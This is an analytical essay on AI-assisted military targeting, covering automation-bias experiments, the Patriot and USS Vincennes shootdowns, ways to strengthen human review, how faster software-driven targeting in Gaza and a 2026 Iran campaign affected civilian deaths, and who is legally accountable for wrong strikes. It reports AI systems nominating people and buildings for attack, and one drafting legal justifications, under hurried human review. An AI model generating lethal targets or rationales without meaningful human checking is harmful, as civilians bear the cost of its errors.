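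The trainees made many mistakes that the software did not cause. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the usual kind for yes-or-no decisions, then even with the clearer footage trainees decided correctly in about 93 per cent of the rifle clips but only 29 per cent of the camera clips, where a mistake meant shooting someone who was no threat. A correct label could have prevented many of these shots, but the trainees seem to have paid little attention to the labels.

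The researchers had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may explain the result. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. An officer reviewing a fused entry about a building he has never seen does not have that confidence.

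### Explanations and confidence scores

Software designers often propose showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between approvals of recommendations from software and from human officers. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper says the more detailed version listed three pieces of source data with each strike. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations.

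An explanation that leads reviewers to approve more targets helps only if it raises approvals more for valid targets than for wrong ones. An accurate explanation for targeting the school in Minab would have been that the Defense Intelligence Agency listed the building as military, which would have made the mistake more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The designs that worked best made people check the output for themselves.

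Statements about reliability can also mislead. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested. This was a reasonable response to what they had read, but the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Neither aircraft study included the numerical scores that a real detector produces. Such a score is useful if about 90 per cent of the nominations marked 90 per cent are valid. The last section's examples of snow and destroyed targets show how easily that can stop being true.

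### How far the tests resemble a targeting cell

In the aircraft test, each person gets one picture, one question and a few seconds. Reviewers in a targeting cell can consult colleagues, lawyers and old records, and sometimes have weeks to do so, so they could perform better than the experiments suggest.

Other differences have the opposite effect. In the aircraft test, people had to commit to their own answer before seeing any advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box first, so has no earlier answer to defend. The test also could not measure errors of omission, such as never looking at a street because the software flagged nothing there.

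Real software may also be right for hours at a time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the earlier example with many valid targets, 1,800 of the detector's 1,880 nominations were right. If reviewers became so used to good nominations that they caught only 20 per cent of the 80 errors, they would let 64 through. A watchful reviewer would let through only 20 errors from the much worse list of 189.

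The participants were also mostly young. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but asked what shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Whether experienced officers catch more wrong nominations than cadets is still unknown.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire with little or no action by its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

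On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed a missile was heading towards them. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft did not correct the mistake. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. On 2 April a Patriot battery, responding to what its system showed as a ballistic missile, shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot.

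Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in the automated aid, and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings contributed. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them well for false alarms.

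Such alarms were likely because coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties during the invasion, while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground and Iraq fired few missiles. As with the detector in a city, even a small error rate created a serious risk that the next object identified as a missile would be a friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this would have had reason to doubt the screen, but they would have had to decide within a minute whether to risk their lives on that doubt.

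### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and the crew suspected that the airliner was an Iranian fighter.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code, and others said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew radioed warnings and received no reply. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

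Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry gives a slightly different account, in which the system supplied correct data and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The large displays did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen during a gun battle. This layout made the correct information easy to miss, and the crew already expected an attack.

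The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His ship did not have Aegis, so better judgement was possible that morning with simpler equipment. His opinion did not reach the Vincennes in time to affect the decision.

Training crews to distrust automation might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made the Vincennes disaster more likely. In both cases the crew needed a quick way to check their conclusion against independent evidence.

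### Soldiers' accounts

People can also be wrong when all their sources agree. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of Army Rangers. The platoon had fought for 20 hours and taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave them permission to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

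Ramos had three sources, but they may not have been independent, because people who know the enemy is approaching are more likely to see the enemy in any movement. He thinks that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines make the decision in close combat, because a person can consider whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. His own story supports the case for better information more directly than the case for human judgement, because human judgement failed in it.

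Paul Scharre, who wrote the study of operational risk discussed earlier, was a Ranger in Afghanistan. He has described a girl of five or six who walked around his team's position with some goats in 2004 while reporting on the team by radio. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it. A machine programmed only to follow the law of war might have fired.

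Neither story shows how often human judgement prevents a wrong attack. An attack on the wrong people may lead to an inquiry, while an officer's rejection of a bad target usually leaves only a log entry. Published cases therefore probably make reviewers look worse than they are.

### Remedies for weak review

A **second reviewer** helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80 per cent of the 99 errors, about four get through. But if ten of the errors come from outdated records, as in Minab, and both reviewers rely on those records, neither can catch those ten. Even if each still catches 80 per cent of the rest, about 14 errors get through, and a third reviewer using the same records would reduce the number only to about 11.

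The second reviewer should therefore use other sources and should not know what the first one decided. American doctrine comes close to this with vetting by outside agencies, but that vetting is optional. A second review also has drawbacks. If each reviewer mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the 90 valid targets, the force loses 17 of them. And if the ten reviewers have to check each other's work, the time for each review of the 1,000 nominations falls from 4.8 minutes to 2.4.

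**Forced delay** would stop anyone from approving a target within seconds. It suits fixed buildings, which will still be there the next day. For the launcher, which may leave within half an hour, or for a Patriot crew with one minute, it could amount to a decision not to fire. A delay also doesn't give reviewers more working hours. If 1,000 nominations arrive every day and each must wait an hour, the ten reviewers still have under five minutes for each. To give them more time per nomination, the commander has to limit the number of nominations or add staff. Making reviewers record their own assessment before they see the software's label, as the aircraft experiments did, would probably help more, though this also takes time.

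Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg News that targets be checked automatically against public maps, which would give the reviewer a source outside the military's own records. These checks would help little with the list of 189 if most of the objects on it are vehicles, because public maps don't show where vehicles are parked. A person should look into each mismatch, since maps can be wrong and an enemy could mark a barracks as a clinic.

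Warnings alone may not be enough, since officials reportedly ignored them before the Minab strike. The software could instead block approval until a named officer records why the warning does not apply. Designers would have to keep false alarms rare, or officers would soon paste in the same reason every time.

**Training on known errors** would address the weakness the British inquiry found in the Patriot crew's preparation. Reviewers could study cases where their own detector confused a crane with a launcher or failed in snow. The cases must also include correct nominations that look doubtful, because reviewers who see only the software's failures may learn to reject everything.

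An army could continue the training on duty by planting false nominations in the daily list, much as airport security systems show screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. This would keep reviewers alert when the detector is usually right. The system would have to remove each planted error once the reviewer had answered, before it could reach a weapon. Planted errors would also let the army measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, which none of the published figures on Maven show. If reviewers caught 80 per cent on a day with 100 nominations and 20 per cent on a day with 1,000, the commander would know that 1,000 was too many.

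## Whether faster targeting means less force or more

A reviewer who catches more errors makes each strike less likely to kill the wrong people, but the total harm from a campaign also depends on the number of strikes. Armed forces usually argue for better targeting by describing its effect on a single strike. Software that makes strikes more accurate also tends to make them quicker to prepare, and a commander can use the time saved for more checking or for more strikes.

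### Deaths per strike and deaths per campaign

The expected number of civilian deaths in a campaign is

deaths = strikes per day × days × deaths per strike

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a day for 60 days and kills one civilian for every five strikes. The table compares that campaign with three others, using invented figures.

| | Strikes per day | Days | Deaths per strike | Total strikes | Civilian deaths |
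|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 60 | 0.2 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Better targeting, same pace | 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Better targeting, triple pace | 300 | 60 | 0.1 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Better targeting, triple pace, half the time | 300 | 30 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 |

If better targeting halves civilian deaths per strike but triples the pace of strikes, total deaths over a 60-day campaign rise by half. Total deaths fall below the original number only if the faster pace also shortens the campaign to less than 40 days. A 30-day campaign would reduce them by a quarter, but it would still use more force, with 9,000 strikes instead of 6,000.

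The supply of targets and the supply of ammunition both limit the number of strikes. A force that runs short of guided bombs has to either slow down, which may prolong the campaign, or switch to unguided bombs, which raises the deaths per strike. A higher limit on acceptable civilian deaths lets commanders approve more strikes and raises the average number of deaths in each.

The enemy also reacts. Hengaw, a human rights group that covers Iran, reported in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) that Iranian troops left their bases for schools, student dormitories and mosques in 2026. Moves like that raise the deaths per strike, however good the attacker's software is.

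A faster pace can also raise deaths per strike. In the earlier example, ten reviewers had 48 minutes for each nomination at 100 a day, but under five minutes at 1,000 a day.

### Why cheaper strikes can multiply

Economists call it a rebound effect when a more efficient technology leads people to use it so much more that the savings shrink or disappear. In the best-known case, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The same effect occurs when a commander saves nine bombs when attacking a bridge and drops them on nine other targets.

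Suppose better accuracy halves the munitions needed per target. The number of targets struck then rises by a factor of 2^e, where e measures how strongly that number responds to the munitions needed per target, and total munitions used change by a factor of 2^(e−1). If e is 0.5, the force strikes 41 per cent more targets but uses 29 per cent fewer munitions. If e is 1, it strikes twice as many targets with the same number of munitions. If e is 2, it strikes four times as many targets and uses twice as many munitions.

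The value of e depends largely on how the force defines its targets. If it targets an opponent's 20 missile launchers, reducing the staff time or ammunition needed for each strike cannot add many more strikes. If it targets the home of anyone who belongs to an armed group, there may be tens of thousands of targets, and every such saving makes more of them worth striking.

### The supply of targets in Gaza

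Israel has fought repeatedly in Gaza since 2008, so its campaigns there allow a rough comparison. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, compiled the number of targets struck in each campaign.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
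| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told the magazine that the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it struck targets about three times as fast and still had targets left after nearly two months. The likely reason is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that recommends buildings to attack. The Israeli military says it produces targets "at a fast pace".

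Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military's targeting system generated 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. The lower figure probably refers to quiet years, since the air force struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014. But another official said the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them, so the supply of targets no longer limited the pace of attacks.

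### What Lavender did

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, describes a system that marks people instead of buildings. Its main sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). At that speed, one officer working eight hours a day could check all 37,000 names in 26 days. An expert quoted by Common Dreams puts the army's accepted error rate at 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it would not have been militants even by the army's own definition.

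The Conversation reports that another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. A man is easier to find at home, but attacking him there exposes his family to the blast. Commanders chose to attack people at home, and software made it practical to do so on a large scale.

Commanders also set how many civilians a strike could kill. One source told +972 Magazine that under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. Another source said that in earlier wars, the army would usually approve a strike on a home in that category only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. The officers interviewed about Lavender gave a higher limit for the first weeks of the war, 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. According to the earlier investigation,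 the army knowingly approved the deaths of hundreds of civilians in one attempt to kill a top commander.

The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It says the Gospel helps it do great damage to the enemy with minimal harm to non-combatants. It also points to its warnings, which included more than 25,000 live telephone conversations by late November 2023. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields, and some of the magazine's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangered civilians.

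Much of this is unverified. The officers are anonymous, and no independent body has published an examination of either system or its records. It is unclear how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked, how the army measured the 10 per cent error rate, or whether reviews took as little as 20 seconds, which Kahn and colleagues doubt. The evidence for the permissive rules is stronger, because officials announced some of them. The chief of staff of the air force said the force no longer fired small warning munitions at roofs "where there is an enemy".

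### Software and rules in Gaza

The effects of software and rules multiply, which makes it hard to say how much harm each caused. In the invented case below, staff can prepare files on 1,000 homes by hand or on 4,000 with software. A strict rule lets them strike 20 per cent of the homes, and each strike kills an average of one civilian. A permissive rule lets them strike 80 per cent, and each strike kills an average of three.

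| | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Files prepared by hand | 200 deaths | 2,400 deaths |
| Files prepared with software | 800 deaths | 9,600 deaths |

The software adds 600 deaths under the strict rule and 7,200 under the permissive one. When an army adopts the software and the permissive rule together, the software therefore does more than speed up the same work, but it doesn't account for all 9,400 extra deaths.

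In Gaza, both the number of targets per day and the harm per target appear to have risen. United Nations data cited by +972 Magazine show that 20 families lost ten or more members in the 2014 war, compared with at least 312 by 11 November 2023. That comes to between three and four such families per 1,000 targets in 2014, and about 21 in 2023. The daily number of targets roughly quadrupled, and the number of such families per target rose about sixfold. These rates are approximate, because armies count targets in different ways and artillery also killed people in both wars.

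Software can explain much of the faster pace, but the looser rules better explain the rise in deaths per target. In the first five days, about half of the targets (1,329 of 2,687) were what the army called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Before 2023, the army's procedure was to attack these only after the residents had left. Attacking them with people still inside doesn't require targeting software. Still, hurried reviews may have added some deaths per target, and with fewer target files the looser rules would have applied to fewer homes.

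### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day; CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) also gives the 13,000 figure. i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* reports that Israel hit about 4,000 targets but counted 10,800 separate strike points and over 18,000 bombs. Counting targets for both countries puts Israel's share of the total at about 24 per cent, but adding Israeli strike points to American targets would raise it to about 45 per cent.

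Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that the two militaries together hit about 1,000 targets a day at first, roughly twice the rate in the opening weeks in Gaza. They hit more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months.

Officials and suppliers give software much of the credit. The Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also drafted legal justifications for the strikes. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that the combined system could read the damage reports after an attack and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

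Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the boldest claim. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make the person at least 1,200 times as productive. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar offered no data on the quality of the targets.

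The first day is weaker evidence of the software's effect than these claims suggest. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the opening attack the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that fixed sites came from lists people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software may still have helped planners turn old lists into attacks quickly. It probably mattered more in later weeks, when staff had to find targets that were not on those lists.

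### Casualties in Iran

*Between Missiles and Repression*, by HRANA, the news agency of the US-based group Human Rights Activists in Iran, counts at least 3,636 people killed between 28 February and 8 April, comprising 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people whose status its researchers could not confirm. Hengaw counts 7,650 dead, of whom only 1,030 were civilians. Iran Human Rights reports that an Iranian government foundation put the total at 3,468, of whom 45 per cent, or about 1,560, were civilians.

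The civilian death counts differ by less than a factor of two, but Hengaw's military toll is more than five times HRANA's, so nobody can say with confidence how many civilians died for each soldier. AFP could not check the Iranian and HRANA totals because of reporting restrictions, according to ARY News' *Iran reports 3,468 dead in war with US, Israel*.

Israel's 12-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025 allows a comparison within the same country. The table uses HRANA's civilian counts for both wars and the militaries' own target counts.

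| | June 2025 | 28 February to 8 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | 900 | about 17,000 |
| Days | 12 | 40 |
| Targets per day | 75 | 425 |
| Civilian deaths | 436 | 1,701 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 targets | 48 | 10 |

Civilian deaths per target fell by almost four fifths, but the number of targets rose nineteenfold, so almost four times as many civilians died. Airwars documented only about 200 civilian deaths in June 2025, and on that count deaths per target would have fallen by about half.

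The fall suggests that fast targeting need not make each strike deadlier, though software may have had little to do with the fall. American forces joined the 2026 campaign from the start, and their targets included ships and remote military sites. Researchers may also have missed more deaths in 2026, because the authorities had cut internet access to about 1 per cent of its normal level.

Changes within the 2026 campaign suggest the opposite. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), by Human Rights Activists in Iran, Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, or about 60 a day. That leaves 258 deaths for the last 16 days, about 16 a day. According to a CSIS analysis in The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026), American forces slowed to 273 targets a day in the last two weeks. Their earlier pace must have been about 380 a day.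 Deaths per day fell by nearly three quarters, while the American pace fell by less than a third.

That pattern would make sense if haste had made the early strikes more dangerous. As the three groups argue, a high pace leaves less time to identify targets, estimate civilian harm and learn from mistakes. But about 3.2 million people had reportedly left their homes by then, so fewer civilians may have been near the targets. Researchers also may not yet have verified all of the later deaths.

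### Software and rules in Iran

In Iran, too, the rules changed along with the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The software made it easier for staff to believe that they could finalise targets in the time they had, and the strike on the school in Minab followed from that hurried preparation.

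Other safeguards had already weakened. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine during 2025. Early in the war, Hegseth disparaged "stupid rules of engagement". Israeli officers described numerical limits on civilian deaths, but no one has published such a limit for the Iran campaign, so outsiders can't test how much a change in the American threshold contributed.

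### The case for speed

The strongest reason for speed is that some targets move. If a truck carrying a ballistic missile will stay beside a block of flats for 30 minutes and approval takes 40, the crew may fire the missile or drive away before a strike is approved. If software cuts approval to 10 minutes, the officer has 20 minutes to look for residents or wait until the truck reaches an empty road. Speed can therefore lower the deaths per strike, provided commanders use the time they save on the same target.

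Speed can also protect people on the attacker's side. The total-harm formula leaves out anyone the enemy would have killed in a slower campaign. Shoval (2026) reports in *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* that Iran had prepared to fire several barrages a day at Israel, each of dozens of missiles, but that after several days its fire settled at about ten missiles a day.

IDF's *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of Iranian launchers were neutralised, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Achievements in Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) cites Israeli estimates of 70 to 75 per cent. The higher figure includes launchers that were only temporarily out of action, so aircraft had to keep watching them. These are the attacker's own figures, but they are consistent with the drop in launches. They support fast attacks on launchers, air defences and command posts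 more directly than fast attacks on other targets.

The claim that speed shortens wars has much less support. The bombing of Iran paused with a ceasefire on 8 April, and the two governments announced a final agreement on 14 June. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States had resumed its attacks by July and that Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Israel hit targets in Gaza faster than in any of its previous wars there, and the fighting still lasted two years, with pauses.

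Defenders of speed can reasonably reply that slower campaigns might have lasted even longer, and that Israel was trying to destroy Hamas in 2023, a larger aim than in earlier wars. But a war ends when one side can't or won't continue, and destroying targets faster brings that closer only if the targets matter enough to the enemy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If the pace of strikes triples and the war is no shorter, deaths per strike must fall by more than two thirds for total deaths to fall.

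### Targets that exist because a force can strike them

Critics argue that a force with spare capacity to strike will look for more targets. If it has 500 available sorties and 100 important targets, it may look for 400 less important ones. A source in the Israeli unit that prepares targets told +972 Magazine that its staff believed they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Senior Hamas leaders usually went into tunnels when a war began, so the software helped the army find the homes of more junior members. Another source said that some of those men "don't really matter for anything".

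A longer target list does not prove the criticism, because the total does not show why each target was added. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli intelligence identified over 5,000 new targets in Iran after the June 2025 war. Some may have been missile stores that had always been valid targets but that analysts had not found earlier. Others may have been added because the air force now expected to have enough bombs for them.

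The American campaign in Iran also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that software can always supply another target commanders will accept. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by O'Connor. Some limit therefore still applied, whether it came from the law, the rules of engagement or the number of places that seemed worth striking.

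The criticism is therefore most convincing where the definition of a target covers a very large group and commanders accept many civilian deaths for each member. Both conditions were met in Gaza in late 2023, if the officers' accounts are right. The criticism is less convincing for a campaign against ships, launchers and air defences, because an enemy has a limited number of them.

### What data would decide the question

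The evidence needed is a record of every strike, including the ones that killed nobody. It would have to include:

- whether a person or a program first nominated the target, and when
- how long each reviewer spent on it and what they could check
- how many civilian deaths staff expected, and the limit then in force
- how many civilians died, according to investigators who visited the site or spoke to witnesses
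- what the strike did to the enemy's ability to fight

If defenders of speed are right, deaths per strike should fall after a military adopts targeting software, and the pace of strikes should drop once the enemy's important forces are gone. The critics' view implies that the pace should stay high while the military value of each new target falls. The nomination dates of the 13,000 American targets would show how many were on a list before the war and how many were added during it.

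Researchers need cases in which only the software or only the rules differ to tell their effects apart. If an army raises its limit on civilian deaths on a known date and keeps the same software, most of any sudden change in harm would probably come from the new limit. If two commands work under the same rules and only one has the software, the difference in harm between them is some evidence of the software's effect.

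In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried a simple version of this using American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He found no evidence that the early software reduced civilian harm, and he reports that harm increased. That result weakens the claim that such tools protect civilians by themselves. But the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

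Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that would count against the software in such a record. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, faster detection added a strike that should not have happened. Comparing the accuracy of strikes planned with and without software would not show that the software had added one.

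The Pentagon may be unable to produce such records for Iran. Human Rights Activists in Iran and Airwars report that a military spokesperson said the use of AI in a particular targeting decision may not be traceable afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that forces that don't assess the effects can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse. Turse reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre has scrapped its database of civilian harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

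## Who answers for a wrong strike

American doctrine holds commanders responsible for their attacks, whatever tools they use. NSPM-11 likewise directs the Pentagon to respect the chain of command, and the text agreed in Geneva keeps responsibility with people.

These statements establish whose job it is to get an attack right. Separate bodies of law determine whether anyone goes to prison or loses a command if it goes wrong, and whether the victims' families receive any money. Those outcomes depend mostly on what the people involved knew before the strike.

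### The launcher that was a water truck

Suppose the long vehicle beside the block of flats was a water truck. Software nominated it as a missile launcher, an analyst passed the nomination and a commander approved the strike. It killed the driver and six residents who had come out with buckets. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- **Careful:** the analyst compared recent images with a second sensor, and everything available pointed to a launcher.
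- **Careless:** live video from another drone showed people filling buckets, but neither the analyst nor the commander opened it.
- **Reckless:** the analyst warned that the vehicle was probably a water truck, and the commander approved the strike anyway.

| Possible consequence | Careful | Careless | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander guilty under the Rome Statute | No | No | Doubtful |
| Commander guilty under customary law | No | Probably not | Probably |
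| His superior guilty through command responsibility | No | No | Only if he failed to prevent or punish a crime |
| Military discipline | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| State owes compensation | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| State may pay voluntarily | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. A commander who sincerely believes that a water truck is a missile launcher does not intend to attack a civilian object. Under article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required mental element. The article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable, so a commander who made it carelessly also escapes conviction.

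Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read article 30 of the Rome Statute as requiring near certainty that the harm would occur, so even a reckless commander, who knew there was a serious risk, might be acquitted.

Other courts have applied a less demanding standard. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not through mere negligence. Under that standard, prosecutors could charge the commander who ignored the analyst's warning, but not the one who failed to open a video.

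The high bar makes sense because people in war decide quickly and with poor information, and few would accept command if every honest mistake could send them to prison. But it also means that misidentification, the most common cause of wrong strikes, mostly falls outside criminal law.

Jurisdiction is another obstacle. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so an American officer would normally face an American court-martial or no trial.

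### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a commander guilty of crimes that his forces commit, even if he did not order them. Prosecutors have to prove that:

1. people under his effective command and control committed a crime under the statute
2. he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to
3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish it, or to report it to the proper authorities
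4. the crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

"Should have known" is close to a negligence standard, which makes article 28 unusually strict for senior officers. But it applies only when someone else has committed a crime. Nobody did in the careful and careless versions of the water truck case, so the joint force commander is not liable under it. The software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Article 28 therefore does not cover a general who puts a detector into service when he should have known that it confuses water trucks with launchers, even though he may have done something worse than the analyst did.

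If the approving officer did act criminally, a general above him who later learned about the analyst's warning and closed the file could be liable for failing to punish or report the crime.

### State responsibility and compensation

A state can be responsible for a wrong strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. A state that breaks international law must make full reparation. The Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, already required a state to answer for all acts by members of its armed forces and to pay compensation for violations.

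In the careless version, the state broke its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. In the careful version it probably did not, because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, not to be right every time. If the state did not break its duty, the families would have no right to compensation.

Enforcing the right is difficult even where it exists, because families usually depend on their own government to bring a claim. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. In 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. Some relatives had also sued in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against the government and the companies that worked on the ship's Aegis combat system,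 because American law shields combat activities from such suits. The water truck driver's family would probably face the same obstacle if they sued the company that made the detector.

Families can also receive "ex gratia" payments, which express sympathy without admitting fault. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them. These payments could help the families even in the careful version, but the military can choose not to pay.

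### Military discipline

Discipline is the main way to hold someone to account for carelessness. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, so the analyst and commander who ignored the live video could face a court-martial. Superiors can also reprimand an officer or remove them from command. Either can end a career, and both require less proof than a conviction.

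Whether this happens depends partly on what superiors ask investigators to find out. An Army inquiry into the Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026 recommended no disciplinary action. But IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the investigators examined only the facts and circumstances, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. An inquiry that recommends no discipline has therefore not necessarily cleared anyone.

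### The responsibility gap

In the careful version, seven people are dead and nobody did anything wrong. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will produce many such deaths, and that this makes the weapons unacceptable. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

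1. A force can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A person can fairly answer for an act only if he or she could control or foresee it.
3. A weapon that learns and selects its own targets may act in ways that neither its makers nor its commander could control or foresee.
4. Neither the makers nor the commander can therefore fairly answer for those acts.
5. The weapon cannot answer for them either, because a machine cannot suffer punishment.
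6. Nobody can fairly answer for those acts, so it is unjust to use the weapon.

In the water truck case, two people approved the attack, so Premise 3 does not describe it. Responsibility is hard to assign in this case because each person relied on someone else. The commander trusted the analyst, the analyst trusted the detector's test results, and the developers assumed that an analyst would check the detections. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

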